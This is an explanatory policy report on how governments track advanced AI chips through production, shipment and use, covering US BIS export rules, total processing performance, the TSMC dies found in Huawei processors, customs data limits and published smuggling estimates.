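# Government visibility into advanced chip supply chains and the case for compulsory data powers

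## How AI chips are made and delivered, and the records this leaves

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. In policy debates the term usually means processors powerful enough to fall under US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100. Making and delivering one involves firms in several countries: a designer, a foundry (which manufactures chips to other firms' designs), memory makers, a packaging firm (which assembles and tests the finished chip), server makers, resellers and a data centre operator. All of these firms keep records, mostly for commercial reasons, but no government holds the full set.

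Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and industry surveys, has had to find out where they go. Governments elsewhere have worried more about running short of chips. Both concerns require visibility, meaning what a government can learn about the making, sale, location and use of chips from records it holds or can obtain. Some people want new compulsory data powers, which would give governments legal authority to require information from firms and penalize them for refusing or lying. Others think existing law is enough, or that paper reports are of little use unless somebody checks the hardware. Much of the disagreement depends on which records exist.

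### From the designer to the remote user

Nvidia designs the H100 but has no factory that could make it. It sends the chip's layout and a purchase order for wafers to TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan. Wafers are the silicon discs on which a foundry prints many copies of a circuit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, above 90 per cent. It also reports that TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. A government that wanted production figures would therefore need answers from very few firms.

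Officials would have to estimate the number of chips from the wafer counts in those answers. The H100's main die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits, measures a little over 800 square millimetres, so a standard wafer has room for about sixty. Some will not work, and foundries closely guard the exact share. Without that figure, an official's estimate would be rough.

The die is then combined with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H100 as one logic die with five of these stacks. Its successor, the H200, has the same die and six stacks of a newer type. The stacks come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC or a packaging firm mounts the die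 and memory on a common base and tests the result, which is the first point at which there is a finished chip to count.

A server maker fits the chips into machines, commonly eight to a server, and puts serial numbers on boards and servers to handle repairs and warranties. For official tracking, Sastry and colleagues suggest a physical identifier on each chip, though they consider it an open question how a manufacturer could add one cheaply without harming the chip. The servers go straight to a large buyer or through distributors and resellers. The data centre operator may own the machines or may only rent out space and power to customers who bring their own (colocation). The end user rents chips by the hour, possibly from another continent.

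| Step | Main records | Who holds them | Does a government normally receive them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Purchase order for wafers, demand forecasts | Designer, foundry | No |
| Foundry | Wafer count, share of working dies | Foundry | No |
| Memory | Supply contract, invoice | Memory maker, buyer | Only a customs entry, if the stacks cross a border |
| Packaging | Count of finished chips, test results | Packaging firm, designer | Only a customs entry, if the chips cross a border |
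| Server assembly | Serial numbers, parts list | Server maker | No |
| Distribution | Invoice, delivery address, customs entry | Seller, buyer, customs authority | The customs entry, and a licence application where the law requires one |
| Data centre | Equipment inventory, lease | Operator, tenant | Rarely |
| Remote use | Customer account, bill by chip-hour | Cloud provider | No |

Governments learn about chip shipments mainly from customs records and licence applications, and the shipping route determines which governments get a customs record. US exporters file their shipments electronically with the federal government. A server assembled in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia doesn't pass through a US port, so the US government receives no such filing, even where US export rules apply to the server. Taiwanese and Malaysian customs each receive an entry, typically listing a tariff category,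 a value and a consignee, but no chip serial numbers.

Rules issued in late 2026 fill in parts of the table. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that foundries and packaging firms now need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, so BIS gets some paperwork from the middle of the supply chain. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data-centre operators there will have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

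### Five things a government might want to know

Officials and commentators often conflate five separate questions: how many chips exist, who bought them, where they are, who owns them now, and who uses them. An honest and complete answer to one can leave the other four unanswered.

Foundries and packaging firms can report how many chips exist, but they don't need to know where the chips end up. Each invoice identifies the buyer in only one sale. Nvidia's invoice may name a server maker as the customer, and the server maker's invoice may name a distributor. Customs entries record where a server was on a particular day, but it can move afterwards, and moves within the country create no customs entry. Ownership can also change through resale, leasing or bankruptcy without the server being moved.

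*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The reseller's records would have shown a real sale to a real company, and an inspector who visited while the chips were installed would have found them in place. Both records would have been accurate without revealing the smuggling. More generally, CNAS concluded in December 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know who possesses AI chips after export.

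It is even harder to know what the chips are used for. Most AI development runs on rented chips, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so a regulator who knew the location and owner of every large cluster would still not know whose models it was training. The cloud provider knows more, since it often bills by the chip-hour and so has to track how much computing each customer buys. But its billing records don't show what the customer did with that computing. This is hard to determine because a chip receives only a long sequence of very low-level instructions, and the customer has good reasons to keep the contents private.

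### Total processing performance

A bare number of chips is also of limited use when one chip can do ten times the work of another. US export rules therefore rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defined it in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the highest rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip could in theory multiply two numbers and add a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. If a chip contains several processing units, their scores add up, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. A TPP of 4,800 brings a chip under the main control. BIS's own example is that a chip reaches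 this figure with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16. (A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also qualify if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre.)

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the main version of the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that saves work by skipping zeros, which the rules disregard. Without sparsity, the rate halves to 1,979 trillion. Datasheet figures already include the factor of 2, so the score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 16,000. At 16 bits, the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long, so the score is the same.

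Legal limits set in TPP can therefore be converted into numbers of chips. The new US rule on remote access to chips has a threshold of 12 million TPP. At about 16,000 TPP per chip, that is 750 H100s, the number The Vanguard USA also gives, citing TechCrunch. (With the unrounded score it is 758.) At eight chips to a server, 750 chips fill about 94 servers. The largest clusters are far bigger. IFP counted 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s at xAI's Colossus site in June 2025, which together come to 3.2 billion TPP, not counting the newer chips there.

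TPP does not measure memory. The H100 and H200 have the same processing performance, as IFP notes, and so the same TPP, but the H200's extra memory makes it better at running finished models. A report that gave only TPP would not show this difference. When BIS made some sales of H200-class chips to China possible in January 2026, it capped both TPP, at 21,000, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor.

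### Why governments want the data

Washington's most pressing reason for wanting visibility into chip supply chains is to enforce export controls. Officials want to catch diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user for which export was not allowed. Their main screening tool is the Entity List, a US list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Exporters check their buyers against it. CNAS argues that the list is easy to get around because a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. To close this gap, data would have to track individual machines from owner to owner. National totals would help little, since rounding could easily hide 2,400 missing chips.

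To anticipate shortages, a government needs aggregate, forward-looking figures on orders, factory capacity, stocks and delivery times for each kind of component, not serial numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), reflects concern about shortages. An applicant must certify, with supporting data, that its exports will not delay orders from US customers or divert foundry capacity from them, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. IFP later estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, because the two use the same memory. That estimate assumes that memory makers cannot expand output at all, so it is best read as an upper bound. To test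 it, a government would need the memory makers' production plans, which exporters do not have.

A third reason is to know who can build powerful AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that large computing clusters are easier to detect and measure than data, algorithms or finished models, and that a government can use them to tell which developers matter and anticipate what they may soon produce. To do this, it needs to know how many chips work together and who controls or rents them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report similar information: the existence and location of large clusters and the total computing power of each. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some of this information is public, such as the chip count for Colossus, and Sastry and colleagues accept that open sources can give a rough picture. They also say that computing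 power is a poor guide to some narrow systems that could be dangerous without needing much of it.

A single reporting form would serve these purposes badly. Serial numbers for every chip would overwhelm an office that only wanted to forecast supply, and quarterly production totals would barely help an investigator find one missing shipment.

### Ways of compelling disclosure

"Mandatory reporting" can mean several things, the mildest of which is a duty to keep records. US export rules already require firms to keep export records for five years, and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS now also expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its own customers. Officials don't see these records until they ask for them, but the evidence should then be available.

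In a one-off survey, a government puts the same questions to many firms. The US version is the Section 705 survey, a mandatory questionnaire under the Defense Production Act. It suits questions about capacity and supply, but the answers start going out of date as soon as they arrive. Regular reports keep the information current but impose a permanent burden. The November 2026 rule requires such reports as a condition of sending certain chips without a licence to US-headquartered companies in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) describes monthly reports by the recipients, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) places the duty on the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. Who reports affects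 what the government can learn, because an exporter knows what it shipped but may not know what the recipient still has.

A targeted demand, such as a subpoena, goes to a named firm for particular documents. It can reach much deeper than a survey, but officials must already suspect something or at least know whom to ask. In an inspection, officials look at the goods themselves. BIS uses the term "end-use check" for a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. The Malaysian smuggler planned for such a visit, so an inspection is most useful when the same machines must be there again at the next one.

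Finally, a government can make disclosure a condition of a licence. Under the January 2026 rule, a firm that wants to sell H200-class chips to China must tell BIS how many units it has shipped to US customers, give the chip's TPP and memory bandwidth, and list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, which confirms what the chips can do but not where they go next. Firms have an incentive to comply because applications without the disclosure face a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. But the method yields information only about firms that apply, so it misses smugglers.

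## What governments know about chip production

No government has published a count of advanced AI chips by design and customer, and probably none has one. Yet production seems to be the easiest stage of the supply chain to count. There are few foundries and memory makers, and only a few plants can mount dies and memory together, so about a dozen firms could together account for almost everything produced outside China.

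Each firm in the supply chain sees only part of the product. A foundry knows how many wafers a customer ordered and which manufacturing process the foundry used, but it may not know what the chip can do. BIS accepted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can forbid a foundry to examine a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even from the file. The designer knows the chip's performance but may have a motive to understate it. The packaging firm knows what went into the finished product, but not necessarily who will use it.

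Analysts outside government usually estimate chip volumes from company accounts. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not the number of chips it sells, so an analyst has to divide revenue by an assumed price. If a designer reports $10 billion of chip sales, that is 400,000 chips at an average price of $25,000, but 250,000 at $40,000. Figures for packaging capacity and memory shipments can narrow the range, but they don't identify the customers. Officials need the firms' own records to do better, and until 2025 the US government had no regular way to get them from foundries.

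### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to learn how they were made and by whom, found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC's recorded customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to a letter to BIS from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

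The committee estimated that the orders were for roughly $500 million worth of wafers and yielded "millions" of dies, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis for both. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had given CSIS a figure of more than two million. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. If each wafer held about 80 dies, TSMC made 4 million, and if between half and three quarters of them worked, Huawei received 2 to 3 million working dies. Uncertainty about the share that worked is enough to change the estimate by a million.

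TSMC could have spotted the problem sooner from its own order records. A foundry knows the area of every die it makes and how many transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. Multiplying the two gives an approximate transistor count, the method BIS later wrote into its rules. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of more than about 333 square millimetres could hold over 30 billion. Analysts usually put the Ascend 910B's die at about twice that size.

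At the time, however, BIS's guidance gave foundries a different warning sign, a product that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. A bare die has no such memory, but the parts list held by whoever packaged the dies would have included it and, for the later Ascend 910C, a second die. Even the foundry's and packager's records together might not have been enough to identify Huawei. An investigator would also have needed Sophgo's delivery records, or at least a comparison between its wafer orders and its sales of its own products. No government was routinely collecting any of this information, and a private laboratory made the discovery by opening a finished processor.

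The committee's letter says that TSMC now faces a possible penalty of $1 billion and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS published its foundry due diligence rule on 16 January 2025 and gave firms until 31 January to comply. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip, whatever the customer says. BIS based the presumption on the process because a foundry can verify it immediately. The presumption therefore also covers many chips unrelated to AI, such as phone processors made on these processes.

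A foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". Approved designers are companies that BIS and other US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Boeing. Foundries may rely on these companies' own statements of how powerful a chip is. Authorized designers have not gone through this vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the countries on two US lists of partners. Neither they nor a parent company can be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They must also agree to give the foundry information that it will pass on to BIS.

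For any other designer's chip, the foundry needs a reliable transistor count for the finished product. The foundry can supply the count itself if it packages the chip outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. Otherwise an approved packaging firm has to supply it, and the first list of approved firms named 24. A count below 30 billion overcomes the presumption that the chip is controlled. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, presumably because ordinary chips will have more transistors by then. Without a reliable count from one of these sources, the foundry has to treat the chip as controlled and obtain any licence required.

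BIS designed authorized status to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days from the date it applied for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications.

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. For each designer, the foundry gives a name and contact, the products and model numbers, and the number sold to that designer that quarter. It also submits a vetting form covering whether the customer is a genuine company, whether it or any other party to the sale is on a US screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems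 to be paying too much. If an answer points to a problem, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

These reports contain production figures by design and customer, but only for a small part of the market. Foundries do not have to report on chips for approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Together, these five companies design most of the advanced AI chips made outside China. (One passage in BIS's explanation refers to foundries reporting on both approved and authorized designers, but the regulation requires quarterly reports only for authorized ones.) BIS reserved the right to demand reports on approved companies that raise security concerns. It was trying to find out about unfamiliar customers, which makes sense for catching another Sophgo, but it cannot calculate the industry's total production from these reports.

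The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders as it placed them. A Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorized, so Sophgo would have needed a foundry or an approved packaging firm to certify a low transistor count, and the Ascend die appears far too large for that. A front company in Taiwan would have had a better chance because it could have claimed authorized status. TSMC would then have had to vet the company and report its purchases, but BIS would still have had to notice that something was wrong.

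CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. It also describes foundries as the main collectors of information about their customers, with the heaviest compliance duties in the supply chain. BIS expected a much lighter burden, forecasting 1,704 additional submissions and 385 additional hours of work. That is about 14 minutes per submission, which may be enough to fill in a form but is hardly enough to investigate who owns an unfamiliar design firm.

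### The November 2026 amendment

The rule in force since 19 November 2026, which also introduced the controls on data centres and on five more countries, makes it harder for foundries to rely on transistor counts. It focuses on designers that are located or have a parent company in China, another country on the US restricted lists, or one of the five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). According to the National Law Review, foundries and approved packaging firms can generally no longer clear such a designer's chip by certifying its transistor count. The designer must be approved or authorized.

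The separate licence requirement for controlled chips from designers with neither status applies whatever the destination.

| Designer | From January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 | Quarterly production report to BIS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Foundry may rely on the designer's statement of performance | Same | No |
| Authorized | Presumption lifted if the designer accepts reporting | Same | Yes |
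| Neither, with ties to China, Malaysia or another listed country | A low transistor count lifts the presumption | A low count generally no longer lifts it | No |
| Neither, with no such ties | A low transistor count lifts the presumption | A low count still works, but a controlled chip needs a licence for every destination | No |

Chinese designers lose the most. CSIS had advised them to send their chips to approved packaging firms outside China, which could then certify the transistor count. That route is now closed, and since Chinese firms can't become approved or authorized, even their modest phone processors would seem to need a licence if a foundry makes them on a covered process. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorized either, according to Holland & Knight, which expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙'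 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, reported worries about lost business for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging firms, whose approved status has become less useful to foreign customers.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. BIS should learn more about who these companies are, because an applicant for approved status has to disclose its ownership and report any material change afterwards. But a designer leaves the quarterly reporting system once it is approved, so BIS will receive fewer figures about designers' chips as more authorized designers become approved.

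### Whether the checks applied between May 2025 and November 2026

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in the same month as the foundry rule. The two regulations were separate but depended on each other. The foundry rule set out when a foundry had to treat a chip as controlled, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send controlled chips to many destinations outside China. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, a foundry could argue that it was free to send dies to an unknown designer in, say, Malaysia without making the checks.

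On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate. This requirement does not replace foundry checks, which exist to uncover Chinese ownership that front companies conceal. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said at the time that the guidance did not restore the duty of TSMC and other foundries to make sure they were not working for Chinese fronts, according to the Financial Express. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, also noted that the guidance did not address due diligence by chip producers.

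John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was more cautious in the August letter. He called the legal situation ambiguous and urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule "remains in effect". He also wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed it all along. The background note in *Moolenaar* (2026), on the committee's own website, describes the foundry checks as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, although BIS had published them separately.

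BIS seems to have considered the foundry rule still in force. When it extended the deadline for authorized designers in April 2026, it estimated how many more applications it would receive, which would have been pointless if the rule no longer applied. The presumption and the reporting duty probably remained in force throughout, while the licence requirement that gave them much of their effect was in doubt. A foundry that skipped the checks would have had a defence, but it might have failed. Morrison Foerster also describe a lack of clarity since May 2025 about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied.

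The November rule removes the problem for the future. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and gives the foundry checks their own licence requirement, one of the two solutions Moolenaar had proposed. It does not establish what happened in the previous eighteen months. Moolenaar had asked BIS in his letter whether it knew of any chips diverted because a foundry had ignored the rule.

### Chips made in China

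Foreign governments cannot compel Chinese chipmakers to report their production. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and its main foundry is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation). Neither company publishes how many Ascend dies SMIC makes. Governments can question the foreign firms that sold SMIC its equipment, which helps them estimate an upper limit on SMIC's capacity but doesn't show how much of that capacity goes to AI chips.

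Outside analysts have to guess how many wafers SMIC devotes to Ascend chips and what share of the dies work. At 80 dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers hold 800,000 dies. If 20 per cent work, that is enough for 80,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each. If 40 per cent work, it is enough for 160,000. Both percentages are realistic, since the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the share for Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. An error in the assumed number of wafers changes the result in the same proportion, and some processors also fail during packaging.

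Memory supply may limit Huawei's chip output further. BIS introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, so analysts also have to guess how many stacks Huawei had stockpiled by then and how quickly Chinese manufacturers could replace foreign supplies.

Published figures for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. The Financial Times had reported a plan for 400,000 (300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs). The Wall Street Journal reported in April that Huawei was set to ship more than 800,000 of the two models combined. If Kessler was right, Chinese AI developers needed foreign chips, legal or smuggled, far more than the Journal's figure would imply.

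The three figures measure slightly different things. Kessler was talking about production capacity and the Journal about shipments, and Huawei could ship processors containing dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo. Two million of those dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. A total that mixes 910Bs and 910Cs is also a poor measure of computing power, since a 910C contains twice as many dies as a 910B. Better estimates would break the total down by model and by the foundry that made the dies.

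## What governments know about where chips go

Governments hold more records of chip shipments than of chip production, but those records were not designed to track a machine from owner to owner. Customs authorities, licensing offices and companies each keep part of the information for their own purposes.

### Customs and licence records

A firm that ships servers out of the United States files an export declaration that lists the product code, quantity, value, destination country and consignee. For controlled goods, it normally adds the export-control classification, which lets officials distinguish advanced AI chips from other electronics.

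Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country leave no such declaration, even if they need a US licence. BIS claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and according to the National Law Review, such a chip stays under US control after it is built into a foreign-made board or server. BIS can ask for the manufacturer's records, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

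Customs authorities abroad classify these shipments under the Harmonized System, a list of broad product codes that nearly all countries share. Code 8542.31 covers all processors and controllers, from data-centre chips to washing machine controllers. Most servers fall under 8471.50, whether or not they contain AI chips. Countries can add digits for finer categories, but only the first six are common to all.

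An analyst can try to estimate the number of AI servers from import prices. Suppose a country imports 4,100 servers under one customs code in a month, worth $80 million in total, and an AI server costs about $400,000. If ordinary servers cost $10,000 each, the total must include 100 AI servers. If they cost $15,000, it includes only about 48, so a $5,000 error in the assumed price of an ordinary server roughly halves the estimate.

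This also assumes that importers tell the truth. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), draws on press interviews with Chinese chip sellers. Most of the sellers said they worked through several distributors and overseas shell companies and used simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

Licence applications are more informative, because BIS can ask who will use the chips and refuse the sale if it isn't satisfied with the answer. But a sale that needs no licence leaves no file, and until November 2026 most sales to non-Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, where demand was growing fastest, needed none. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly listed among the ten largest importers of AI chips during those years, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).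 Licence files also record only planned shipments, and the licence holder may later ship fewer chips than BIS allowed, or none.

Resale is even harder to track. US rules cover some transfers between companies within a foreign country, but before the November rule, companies generally did not have to report transfers that needed no licence. The delivery address may also belong to the operator of a colocation site who owns none of the machines inside. The operator knows how much space and power each tenant rents, but may not know which chips the tenant has installed or who owns them.

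Power data would probably reveal a large removal of chips. The 2,400 chips that a smuggler installed in Malaysia to fool inspectors would fill 300 servers. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the servers would draw about 3 megawatts under heavy load, and the site's power readings would fall when they left. If the smuggler never ran them, the readings might never have risen, which would itself be suspicious. Operators keep these readings for billing, so the power figures that Malaysia plans to collect could be more useful than they sound.

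### Company accounts and inspections

Company accounts are public and audited, but they show where the money came from rather than where the chips went. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore because it sorted sales by the customer's billing address. Nvidia said in the same report that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices and that goods shipped there brought in less than 2 per cent of revenue. Anyone who took the 18 per cent as a measure of deliveries to Singapore would have overstated them by a factor of nine or more.

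Nvidia and other chip companies often don't know where their chips end up, though they could find out a good deal more than they publish. Grunewald and Fist blame this partly on the law. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so a company has reason to do only the checks needed to avoid legal trouble. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. The problem extends beyond obscure shell companies. The US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a restricted list, according to The Vanguard USA.

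An end-use check is the only one of these sources in which an official sees the hardware, but BIS has few people to carry out checks. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reported that the agency had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what BIS can investigate inside China, so its officers can more easily carry out inspections in the countries that chips pass through than in China, where BIS suspects they end up.

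### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company might not need to smuggle chips if it could buy them through a subsidiary in another country. Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence for advanced chips sold to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer operates. For about a year, it was unclear whether BIS was still enforcing this requirement.

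The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, moved the requirement for the most powerful data-centre chips into the same section of the regulations as the rule's own worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, exporters were unsure whether it had also suspended the older requirement.

On 29 May 2026 an unsigned paper claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. BIS responded on 31 May with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that the license requirement still applies to Chinese-owned companies in every country outside the United States. BIS argued that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule affected only sales to other buyers. In June, BIS's *Frequently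 Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips. This mattered because data centres usually buy AI chips already installed in servers.

Officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), which carried Reuters' reporting, quoted a BIS spokesperson as saying that the agency had only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Reuters itself described a gap that the administration had left open for a year. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported an internal dispute over whether the administration had created a loophole and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

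Lawyers mostly took a position between the two. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described the problem as an ambiguity created by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing had criticized the guidance but that lawyers saw it more as a clarification than as a new restriction. The legal duty may well have remained in force throughout while some sellers behaved as if it hadn't. The sellers' behaviour matters more for estimating how many chips reached Chinese subsidiaries.

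The only public figure comes from one unnamed person in the chip industry, who told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Reuters said the source had deep knowledge of the supply chain but did not explain how the source reached the figure, and the phrase could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who also criticized the foundry checks, thought that Chinese companies had "very likely" bought the chips at scale, but he gave no number.

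Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already told it in a letter that it needed a licence for such sales. That could be consistent with the industry estimate, even though Nvidia makes most of the world's data-centre AI chips. A letter of this kind binds only the company that receives it, and Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors. Those firms could have sold servers to a Chinese subsidiary, possibly without Nvidia knowing. Some of the total could also be other designers' chips. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

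The guidance gave BIS no new data to settle the matter. It reminded companies how to report their own violations but did not require anyone to count the chips already delivered. Genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. BIS had no records of sales for which nobody had sought a licence, so it would have to reconstruct them from the files of server makers and resellers.

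### Smuggling estimates

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is by Grunewald and Fist, who put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They collected cases reported by journalists, allowed for doubt about the reports' accuracy, and used a probabilistic model to extrapolate to unreported cases.

Most of the median comes from reports with little detail or from extrapolation. Three of the cited cases have dollar values: a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, another order worth $103 million, and $390 million worth of servers over which Singapore arrested three people. The first order works out to $50,000 per chip, and at that price the three cases total about 12,000 chips, less than a tenth of the median.

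As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards. This implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, which is close to the median. But they describe the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have advertised the same chips, and some may have had none. The listings also cover stock at one moment, so even accurate listings can't be used to determine how many chips arrived that year.

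The paper is inconsistent about the lower end of the range. The summary's range starts at 10,000 chips, but according to the main text the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000. In October 2023 the same authors gave even odds that smugglers would take more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Their median for 2024 has since risen elevenfold, largely because journalists began to report much bigger deals. The estimate could rise or fall again with press coverage, even if the number of chips smuggled stayed the same.

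Some independent evidence suggests the trade was large. Smuggled chips would normally be expensive if they were scarce, but according to press reports cited in the paper, they cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. Chinese developers also had a strong motive to buy, since only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

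Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. For running finished models, the range was 1 to 30 per cent, with a median of 6 per cent. The width of the training range matters for policy, because a costly tracking system would do little to slow Chinese AI development if the true share were 1 per cent, while a share of 40 per cent would make smuggling one of the main ways around the controls.

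Later figures are narrower in scope. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months, or about 20,000 chips if each sold for $50,000. The industry source's "hundreds of thousands" refers to sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Those chips may have stayed abroad, so the figure can't simply be added to an estimate of chips smuggled into China.

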